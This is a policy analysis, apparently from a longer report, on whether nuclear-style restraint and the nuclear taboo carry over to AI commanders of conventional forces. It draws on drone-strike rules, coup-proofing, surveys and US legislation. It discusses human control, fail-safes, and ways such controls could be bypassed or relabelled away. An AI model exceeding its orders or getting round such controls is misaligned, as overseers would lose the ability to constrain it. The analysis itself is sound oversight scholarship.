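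In February 2025, Hegseth signed a directive that again gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), a National Security Council spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" for holding back the troops. A defense official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

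The repeated reversals of the drone-strike rules followed changes of president. Harm and speed cannot explain them, because a single drone missile was no more harmful and no slower in 2022 than in 2018. The rules also varied by place. Biden's stricter rules exempted Iraq and Syria, although the same missile could kill as many civilians there as elsewhere.

The need for speed does explain why American forces could carry out a defensive strike when they or a designated partner were in imminent danger, usually with authorisation from the regional command rather than the White House. Air defenders may also fire to protect themselves, even under weapons hold. A government that requires approval for planned attacks by an AI commander would probably make the same exception, and would then have to decide whether the software itself could judge that danger was imminent.

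The history of drone strikes shows that a state can apply something close to the nuclear preference for restraint to a small conventional weapon. But that preference is fragile when it depends on a memorandum, because a new president can replace a memorandum by signing a new one, whereas removing the locks from thousands of warheads takes money and technicians.

### Armies whose rulers fear them

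Some governments restrain their whole army because it might overthrow them, using methods that political scientists call coup-proofing. A ruler might promote loyal officers over capable ones, discourage units from training together, require permission from the capital for movements, and stop commanders from talking to each other. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argues that these practices make armies much worse at fighting, because modern battle depends on skilled officers who can coordinate and act on their own.

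Talmadge compares the same army under different controls in her account of Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Saddam Hussein had organised the army largely to protect himself from a coup, and it performed poorly despite being well equipped. After serious defeats in 1986, he loosened the restrictions on some units, particularly in the Republican Guard, which could then train realistically and plan large operations. In 1988 Iraqi forces retook the Faw peninsula in about two days. Looser control was not the only cause, since Iraq also had better intelligence and used chemical weapons, and Iran was exhausted. But the timing supports her argument that Saddam loosened control when he began to see losing the war as a greater danger than his generals.

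Coup-proofing shows that a government will give up a lot of fighting power to prevent unauthorised use of conventional forces. But the government fears their use against the ruler, so a system designed to stop a tank division from driving on the capital may do nothing to stop it from shelling a village across the border.

China has a milder and more permanent form of political control. Its army belongs to the Communist Party, following Mao's principle that the Party commands the gun. The party leader normally chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Political commissars share authority with military commanders throughout much of the armed forces.

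The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built a "virtual commander" for large computer war games. The software took the role of the senior human commander and could run the simulated forces without human intervention. The newspaper reported that the researchers had confined it to the laboratory, and it linked this to the Party's insistence on holding command. Confinement in 2024 is weak evidence of a lasting prohibition. The Party's insistence may well explain it, but armies normally test unfinished software in simulation, and the exercises also needed a substitute for senior officers who rarely had time to take part.

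Fear of a coup might encourage a ruler to use an AI commander, because software has no factional or family ties within the army. If Saddam could have directed his divisions through a system that accepted orders only from him, he might not have had to choose between loyal generals and competent ones. He would instead have had to worry about the programmers and anyone who could send the system a false order. A ruler in that position would closely guard access to the software but give it wide authority over the battle, so his tight control over access would offer little protection to the people facing his forces.

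### Armies that teach officers not to ask

Many Western armies teach mission command, which is nearly the opposite of coup-proofing. A superior explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. If a captain has orders to take a bridge so that a brigade can cross, and finds it destroyed, he should look for a ford without waiting for new instructions. The idea owes much to the Prussian and German armies, and the US Army has made it part of its doctrine.

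Militaries delegated authority in this way before they had any doctrine for it. Feaver and Geers note that for centuries naval captains sailed with written orders on what to do once out of contact. They also quote Dave Deptula, a retired American lieutenant general, who advised leaders in 2014 to "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level". In 2015 a Naval War College paper by Wilson McGraw, a Marine major, recommended similarly decentralised command for cyber operations.

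Mission command, which trains officers to act without asking permission, is a strong reason to doubt that nuclear habits would carry over to conventional forces. An officer with twenty years of that training may see an AI commander that keeps asking permission as a bad subordinate. Such officers learn to worry about the harm done by waiting, much as officers trained on nuclear weapons learn to worry about the harm done by acting without an order.

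However, American doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and a commander is supposed to give less freedom to subordinates who lack them. The captain looking for a ford knows without being told that he should not cross through a neutral country. A commander who doubts that software understands such things could follow mission command faithfully and still give it narrow, detailed orders. Those limits would loosen as the commander came to trust the system, even if that trust was undeserved, as it was for the Patriot crews of 2003.

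### The anti-ship Tomahawk

Commanders have sometimes been reluctant to use autonomous weapons even without political pressure. In the 1980s the US Navy carried an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. It could fly more than 250 nautical miles, then search for a target with its own radar. The flight took about half an hour, during which a warship at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles. By the time the missile arrived, the intended ship might be gone and a merchant vessel might be in its place.

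The Navy withdrew the missiles in the 1990s and converted many of them to attack targets on land. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) treats the missile as an early autonomous weapon and describes officers' doubts about whether it would find the right ship. Those doubts do not by themselves show that the Navy withdrew the missile because it did not trust a machine to choose the target.

The timing suggests that the Navy's changing needs also mattered. Officers had the same doubts throughout the 1980s, but the Navy kept the missile while it faced a large Soviet fleet. It gave the missile up after that fleet had ceased to be much of a threat and land targets had become more important. Distrust probably made the decision easier, but it had not been enough on its own. The Navy has since developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk, which fits both explanations, because China now has a large fleet and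 newer missiles have better sensors and can receive updates in flight.

An officer who distrusts a missile's targeting may fear that it will sink a neutral ship, which is a concern about "never", or that it will find nothing and waste an expensive weapon, which is a concern about "always". Only the first resembles negative control. The rejection of LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that Pentagon leaders thought too likely to attack the wrong target, is better evidence of that kind of caution.

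### Which feature best predicts tight control?

The table compares these cases. Its entries for harm and political sensitivity are rough judgments.

| Case | Harm from one error | Time to decide | Political sensitivity | Who authorises | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chemical and biological agents | Up to thousands of deaths | Days or more | High | Officials who certify staff | Tightened to match nuclear practice |
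| Cyber operations unlikely to kill | Usually low | Seconds in defence, months in attack | Medium to high | President, later defense secretary | Loosened in 2018, mostly kept in 2022 |
| Cyber operations likely to kill | One death or many | Usually months | Very high | President under the 2012 rules | No public sign of loosening |
| Planned drone strikes outside war zones | A few to dozens of deaths | Hours to weeks | High | President or commanders, depending on the administration | Tightened 2013, loosened 2017, tightened 2022, loosened 2025 |
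| Armies under coup-proofing | Loss of power for the ruler | Minutes to days | Extreme | Ruler | Loosens when a foreign enemy seems more dangerous |
| China's virtual commander | None in simulation | Minutes to days in a real war | Very high | Human commanders under the Party | Confined to simulation in 2024 |
| Units under mission command | A few to hundreds of deaths | Minutes to hours | Low in open war | Subordinate officers | Delegated by doctrine |
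| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Loss of a ship's crew | Half an hour in flight | High if the ship is neutral | Naval commanders | Withdrawn in the 1990s, new version later |

Political sensitivity is the best predictor of tight control. Leaders keep a decision for themselves when a mistake could cause a diplomatic crisis, embarrass them at home or remove them from power. This explains why one drone strike in Yemen could need the president's approval while a deadlier artillery barrage in a war did not. Political sensitivity also explains coup-proofing, whereas the number of people a single error could kill cannot.

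Potential harm is the next best guide to how much control leaders want. It explains why the Personnel Reliability Program spread and why cyber policy draws a line at killing. Speed is a poor guide to the level of control, but it predicts well which exceptions leaders allow, such as emergency cyber actions and defensive drone strikes.

Political sensitivity is hard to use as a measure, because one can always call a decision sensitive after a president takes charge of it. To be useful, it must be judged by signs visible beforehand, such as whether an attack would fall outside a declared war zone, affect a neutral country or give someone the means to seize the government. Even these signs are only partly reliable, since Trump loosened the rules in 2025 even though Yemen and Somalia were still outside the recognised war zones. The cases are also few and mostly American.

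If this pattern held, an AI commander would be most tightly restricted in a small operation far from any recognised war, where each attack could become a scandal, and least restricted in a large war that the government feared losing, even though it would control the most weapons there.

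## Is there a taboo against AI command comparable to the nuclear taboo?

There is no taboo against AI command comparable to the one against nuclear weapons. People in many countries object to machines deciding whom to kill, but the objection weakens when researchers describe a particular system, and pollsters have mostly asked about weapons rather than command. Still, the difference is smaller than it appears. Many Americans would accept nuclear use in some circumstances, and the United States began fitting locks to its warheads before the nuclear taboo had fully formed.

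### More than a prudent rule

A taboo is a prohibition that people follow without weighing the advantages of breaking it, and they think badly of anyone who suggests doing so. Someone who refuses to eat human flesh, for example, would not be interested in a scientist's proof that it was safe, whereas someone who avoids raw chicken out of prudence might eat it if given such a proof.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald defined the nuclear taboo in 1999 as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons", together with an expectation of awful consequences for whoever breaks it (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). In her account, nobody designed the taboo, and it did not exist in 1945. A Gallup poll that August found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at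 a National Security Council meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, because they wanted to use such weapons like any others.

Peace movements, governments without nuclear weapons and diplomats at the United Nations kept insisting that these weapons were uniquely wrong, and each war that ended without nuclear use made the next use harder to imagine. By the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders barely considered using nuclear weapons, although Iraq had none with which to retaliate.

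T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls this a tradition of non-use, which is weaker than a taboo. He thinks leaders held back largely because they feared for their reputations and did not want to set a precedent. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when nuclear use would bring a large military advantage, so they are hard to tell apart while nuclear use seems both wrong and unwise.

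### A line that both sides can see

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained why states find it easier to keep to a limit of no nuclear weapons than to a limit of a few. Enemies at war can rarely negotiate, but both can recognise "none" without discussing it. If they tried to settle on a few small weapons, fired only at sea, they would have to agree how few, how small and how far from land. Each side could then push the limit a little without clearly breaking it.

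The rule "no machine decides" is less simple than it sounds, because machines can take over a decision by degrees. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) describes a scale of human control drawn up by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one end, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Further along, the person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests, and beyond that the program chooses and the person has a limited time to veto. An army could move a brigade along this scale over ten years without taking a step that looked like the first use of a forbidden weapon.

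Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's head replied that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, consider it difficult to verify which mode the drones were in. A nuclear explosion would leave no such doubt. Violations are hard to punish or even condemn when nobody can confirm them.

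### Would Americans keep to the nuclear taboo?

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans reject nuclear use outright or weigh its advantages. They showed people a mock news story in which al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and the United States could destroy it with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Both options would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the researchers randomly set the conventional strike's chance at 90%, 70% or 45%.

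About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two strikes were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance of working. If most people had held a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, that share should have barely changed. Opponents of nuclear use mainly worried that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is a prudential reason rather than a moral one.

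Sagan and Valentino made the choice harsher in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the invasion that followed had stalled. The president could continue the ground war and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the strike. In a different group, who were told the strike would kill two million civilians, about 48% still preferred it.

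Another group read that the Air Force would kill the 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs, and about two-thirds preferred that attack to more ground fighting. Aversion to nuclear weapons in particular therefore changed the answer of only about one person in nine. The number of civilian deaths also made little difference, although every version described a deliberate massacre.

Critics have replied that leaders, not the public, order nuclear strikes, and that Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about leaders. Respondents also answered alone after reading a short story, whereas in a real crisis they would first hear allies, bishops and retired generals denounce the plan. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argued in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that Americans take the rule against killing civilians more seriously than the Mashhad result suggests, especially when a survey prompts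 them to think about it. These objections are fair and apply equally to surveys on military AI. If survey respondents' willingness to break a norm disproved a taboo, it would also disprove the nuclear taboo.

### What people think of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries similar questions about military AI. The polling company Ipsos conducted it online between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units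 "without human intervention".

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system lowest of all. The table gives average ratings for two of the lethal uses. Its last column shows average agreement, also on a 1-to-7 scale, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide life and death |
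|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so only the British, on average, considered the autonomous system more inappropriate than appropriate. Removing the human lowered the rating by between 0.2 points in Taiwan and 0.65 in Germany. People evidently care about human control, but a taboo should produce a much bigger drop.

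Oddly, people agreed strongly with the principle in the last column but only mildly approved of the autonomous system. Some may have pictured it shooting down missiles or destroying empty vehicles, since the question called it a defence system. Others may have thought that whoever switched it on was in control. People also tend to agree with high-sounding statements in surveys. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance.

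But even the respondents who most firmly opposed lethal autonomy in principle did not apply that principle very strictly. The researchers measured this opposition by combining the question in the last column with two others. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, a one-standard-deviation rise in opposition went with a rating for the autonomous system only 0.17 lower, while the same rise in the belief that AI benefits society went with a rating 0.74 higher. Respondents' general opinion of AI therefore predicted their rating of the system much better than their opposition to lethal autonomy did.

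The researchers were surprised to find that people who worried more about the risks of AI were also slightly more favourable to its military use. They suggest that some people who find AI dangerous conclude that their own country should have it. Fear may therefore make military AI more acceptable, although it helped to make nuclear weapons unacceptable.

The averages probably overstate support somewhat, because people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to give no rating at all. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and 28.5% of French respondents did so for all six uses, compared with 6.6% of Chinese respondents. The main models use statistical estimates for the missing answers, but the averages in the table leave them out.

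Earlier polls used blunter questions and found more opposition. In 2013 Carpenter found that 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Ipsos polls for campaigners found 61% opposed across 26 countries in 2018 and across 28 countries in 2020.

Michael Horowitz suspected that people were answering questions about autonomous weapons without any context, so he ran two experiments with Americans, published as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Respondents became significantly more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. According to Jungherr and colleagues, later work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey found that some opponents object on moral grounds, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well. This resembles the 2013 nuclear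 result, in which many people dropped their objection to nuclear weapons once these had a clear advantage.

None of these polls asked about an AI commander. The nearest question in the nine-country survey was about AI that only suggests attack options. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, has come closer by asking fellow officers about AI in tactical and strategic decisions under human or machine oversight, but he mainly wanted to know whether they trust and support such systems, not whether they consider them forbidden. People might object less to an AI commander than to an autonomous weapon, because human crews could still fire the weapons, or they might equally object more, because it would decide who lives and dies across a whole battlefield.

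### Why the landmine campaign is a poor model

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, has tried to create a prohibition. By the spring of 2020 it had 160 member organisations, and 30 governments supported a ban. It took its strategy and some of its staff from earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs.

The campaign against landmines had advantages that this one lacks. Campaigners had photographs of people who had lost legs, and field hospitals' figures on how many had. They could argue that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, so using one breaks the existing legal rule against indiscriminate attacks. Studies also suggested that mines had little effect on who won a war. When a few powerful states held up a ban in the United Nations forum, where decisions need consensus, sympathetic governments negotiated their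 own treaty outside the forum in 14 months.

A campaign to ban a weapon can succeed without large numbers of victims. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had made much use of them. But the harm from these lasers was easy to convey, because anyone can imagine going blind and the Red Cross could bring in doctors to describe what a laser does to an eye.

Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wound as one steered by a pilot, and the two may be the same model with different software settings. Because autonomy is a capability rather than a type of weapon, it is hard to write a treaty that specifies what states must destroy. The objection that machines can't distinguish soldiers from civilians may also stop being true, because engineers could improve the machines until they do so better than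 frightened soldiers.

An AI commander would be even harder to campaign against because it isn't a weapon. In the river example, the software might order an attack on the road that kills a family in a car, but a human crew would load and fire the howitzer, so a photograph of the scene would look like a photograph of any other shelling.

Campaigners could instead argue that killing someone on a machine's decision violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They could then demand a general duty to keep humans in control of attacks, without defining a forbidden category of weapon. Such a duty suits AI command much better because it can cover orders as well as drones. But it lacks Schelling's bright line, so governments that accept it can still argue for decades about how much control is enough.

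### Norms that come from use

Bode and Huelss think that scholars pay too much attention to public debate about weapons and too little to how armed forces use them. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. Engineers, trainers and crews settle on a way of using a weapon because it is efficient. After enough repetition it becomes normal, and it may then change what people believe is right, even if nobody has voted on it and the public has never heard about it.

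Later work by Bode and colleagues uses air defence as an example. To control such a system properly, an operator needs to understand how it picks targets, know the wider situation, and have a real chance to question its output. Bode and colleagues argue that decades of automation have left operators with a smaller but more complicated job, in which they often meet none of these conditions. This description fits the Patriot crews of 2003 well. Bode and colleagues call reduced human control "an emerging, if not publicly expressed, norm".

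The order of events also supports their argument. The nuclear taboo grew over decades in which nobody used nuclear weapons after the two attacks of 1945. Automated conventional weapons, by contrast, have been in service since about 1980, and crews have fired them in several wars. A military that has relied on Phalanx or Patriot for a generation is unlikely to come to see machine targeting as unthinkable.

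But early use doesn't always prevent a later prohibition. Armies used mines for more than a century before most states banned them, and states prohibited the use of poison gas in 1925, after it had injured or killed huge numbers of soldiers in the First World War. In both cases, the harm to victims turned opinion against the weapon. The best-known successes of automated weapons are intercepting missiles before they hit ships or other targets, which few people find horrifying.

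Practice can also tighten control, as it did after the second Patriot shootdown. A habit is not necessarily a norm, since a crew may rely on the software because they have ten seconds to act, and would gladly take more time. Bode and colleagues have good evidence that human control has shrunk in air defence. To show that a norm has formed, they would also need evidence that officers regard the smaller role as proper and not merely unavoidable.

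### A reason to automate nuclear threats

If any decision should stay with humans, it is the decision to start a nuclear war. Yet a government might make its threats more believable by handing even that decision to a machine. A threat of nuclear attack against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer was to take a real risk of losing control. He imagined two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe him, but if he moves about near the edge, the other may give in before he slips.

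Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an automatic launch system could have the same effect, since a computer does not fear retaliation. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened NATO with nuclear attack if it intervened. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO forces intervening, while others read that humans would control the launch.

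*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made members of the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. Among members of parliament, it raised support for backing down by nine points.

The parliamentarians were more willing to give in to the automated threat, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. The public, unlike the parliamentarians, thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident. People who read the automated threat also wanted more military spending and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament than people who read only a vague threat, so a state that made an automated threat might end up facing a better-armed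 enemy.

The experiment measured how the threatened country reacts, so it can't show whether Russians, or anyone else, would regard an automated launch as forbidden. It does suggest a motive for weakening human control that is unrelated to speed or jamming. A government could get some of the same benefit by bluffing, because foreign inspectors are unlikely to see the launch software. Humans would secretly remain in charge, but a nuclear-armed state's public boast that they were not would be unlikely to strengthen a taboo.

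Commanders have less reason to automate conventional threats than nuclear ones to make them credible. If a general threatens to shell troops who cross a border, they already have good reason to believe him, so he gains little by handing the decision to software. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the conventional case to future research, but they regard automated drones as far less risky than automated nuclear launch because drones are far less destructive.

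### Absent, forming or eroding?

There is no comparable taboo against AI command of conventional forces. Armed forces openly buy software that moves them toward it. Chinese researchers confined their virtual commander to the laboratory, apparently because of the Communist Party's hold on the army rather than moral horror.

A taboo might form against weapons that kill without human intervention, since people in all nine countries agree with the principle and like the autonomous system least. But their dislike is mild and depends partly on circumstances, and no single event has shaped opinion of autonomous weapons as Hiroshima shaped opinion of nuclear ones. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 will decide what to do next about such weapons. A treaty could strengthen the dislike, though it would not create a taboo on its own.

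The surveys found 61% opposed in 2020 and mild acceptance in 2026, but their questions were too different to show a decline in opposition. The earlier polls asked about autonomous weapons in general, while the later one described a defence system on a battlefield. The shrinking role of air-defence crews does not show that a taboo is eroding either, because armies never treated automated missile defence as forbidden.

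Nuclear launch by machine comes closest to being taboo. But in 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued under their own names in a respectable defence publication that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system. Most experts rejected the idea, but a true taboo would have made it hard to propose.

### Does negative control need a taboo?

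American history suggests that a state can introduce negative control without a taboo on using the weapon. When Kennedy ordered permissive action links, American troops in Europe were training to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. The worries that led him to order these locks would have justified them even on a weapon that nobody thought wrong to use.

The nuclear taboo also differs from the locks because it restrains the president himself. An army with no moral objection to AI command could still want to be certain that its software never exceeds its orders.

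A taboo on AI command might even make it harder to limit AI commanders. If it were disgraceful to admit that a machine was in command, an army could call the system an adviser and have an officer approve all its proposals without reading them. Officially there would be no AI commander, so nobody would have to limit what the system could do.

A taboo probably matters more for keeping controls than for introducing them. A president who removed the locks from nuclear weapons would probably face an outcry, whereas presidents have rewritten the rules on drone strikes with little political backlash. Few voters would notice if the controls on an AI commander were removed, and an officer with the right password might be able to switch them off within hours.

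## What do current rules say about AI in nuclear launch and in conventional war?

American policy has kept a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have jointly endorsed that principle. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets once a human has sent it into action. In June 2026 a Senate committee wrote both standards into one draft law, but Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November. These rules mostly concern launch decisions and individual weapons, so it is unclear how they would apply to an AI commander.

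### Promises about nuclear launch

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted in ScheerPost's *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that reach the president. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022.

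An administration can drop such a policy at any time, so four members of Congress tried to put it into law in 2023. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not "subject to meaningful human control", but it did not pass. Congress later included a milder statement of policy, with no penalty for violating it, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The statement is that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

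In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting. They set a much looser standard for military AI in general, agreeing only that countries should develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

The two governments probably gave up little by making the nuclear promise, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision. They also announced no way to check each other's launch systems. The statement is good evidence of what both governments consider acceptable to say in public, but weaker evidence of how either would build its command system under pressure.

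### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), says this requirement does not mean manual control. A human might study the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself.

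At the river crossing, an officer who checked for civilians and then released forty drones might meet this standard without approving any of the forty attacks. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". This vagueness is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone searching a town. But it also means the human role can become much smaller before anyone clearly breaks the rule.

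The directive's firmest requirement is a review of the weapon itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive also exempts from this review some defensive weapons that protect crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, an exception consistent with the history of Phalanx and Patriot.

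Another provision is closer to negative control because it applies the nuclear preference for restraint to conventional weapons. Testing must show that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. Each autonomous drone at the river would therefore have to stop or ask an operator before attacking beyond the highway or after 06:00. The provision would not clearly apply to an AI commander that sent human gunners a target beyond the highway, because the howitzer and its crew are not an autonomous weapon.

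Congress has so far focused on making the Pentagon report what it does under the directive. Successive defence acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon must say how long it expects a waiver to last, but Basumallik and colleagues identify a gap because it need not send a new notice if the waiver lasts longer.

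On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump issued a national security memorandum ordering Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This comes close to requiring that AI never exceed its orders, but the quoted words don't specify how to ensure this.

In his own AI strategy memo, issued in January, however, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about how quickly the department adopts AI, not about when a weapon should fire. Even so, the officials responsible for warhead safety seem very unlikely to accept the same tradeoff.

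### Two standards in one bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would apply however capable the AI was and however closely it was supervised.

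The draft does contain a prohibition on the conventional side, but with a large qualification. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the text as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not define it. Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), a summary of the bill on which the committee based its text, lists the conventional and nuclear prohibitions close together. The nuclear one bars AI from making a specific decision, while the conventional one allows autonomous force if there is enough human judgment somewhere in the process.

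The committee tried to define that judgment more concretely. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. These requirements are substantial, and an army that followed them would be much better able to investigate why an AI system had attacked a ferry.

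A nuclear missile protected by a code lock can't be launched unless its crew receives the code, whereas a supervised weapon continues its attack unless a person intervenes. Patriot's semi-automatic mode similarly required an operator to approve firing, while its automatic mode fired unless the operator stopped it. The Senate draft would permit either arrangement for conventional weapons if the Pentagon judged the human role appropriate.

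The prohibition on machine decisions has therefore not transferred to conventional war, even in the strictest text to get through the committee. A weaker duty of supervision applies instead, and that duty may not have transferred from the nuclear rules either. The Pentagon adopted its standard of human judgment for autonomous weapons in 2012, ten years before the posture review promised a human in the loop, so the similarity does not prove that anyone borrowed the idea from nuclear command.

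The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but leaves out much of the "informing" that the 2022 policy covers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include it. An AI system could therefore recommend what to destroy and how, as long as a human made the final decision to launch.

Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) groups nuclear command with autonomous weapons, intelligence support for lethal targeting, and decision support in fast-moving operations. The defense secretary could designate any of these a "high-consequence" use of AI. The bill comes closer to treating conventional command like nuclear command, because it classifies systems by the decisions they affect, whether or not they are weapons.

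The committee's draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the same bill also directs the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". Meanwhile, the office that would have to test these systems in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This could be useful if an AI commanded forces, because an identified person would be responsible for the battle. The Pentagon would still decide how much that person had to approve.

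The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a motion to move towards debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, but the biggest disputes it identified were over total spending and Iran. On 28 November, Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the final version.

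The AI provisions could survive even if this bill fails. Jack Reed, who wrote the parent bill with Chris Coons, is in line to chair the Senate committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions in June.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine bears more directly on AI command than its weapons directive does, because it sets out how American forces decide what to attack, regardless of who or what fires. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the revised document for a report that NDTV carried in June.

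The new version describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". A chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries, two of the usual reasons for delegation, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This describes the present, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It is also true only if AI is defined narrowly, because Phalanx has been able to select and shoot at incoming missiles by itself for decades. Like "appropriate", "critical" is open to interpretation, so the Pentagon could exclude a decision from the promise by deciding that it was no longer critical.

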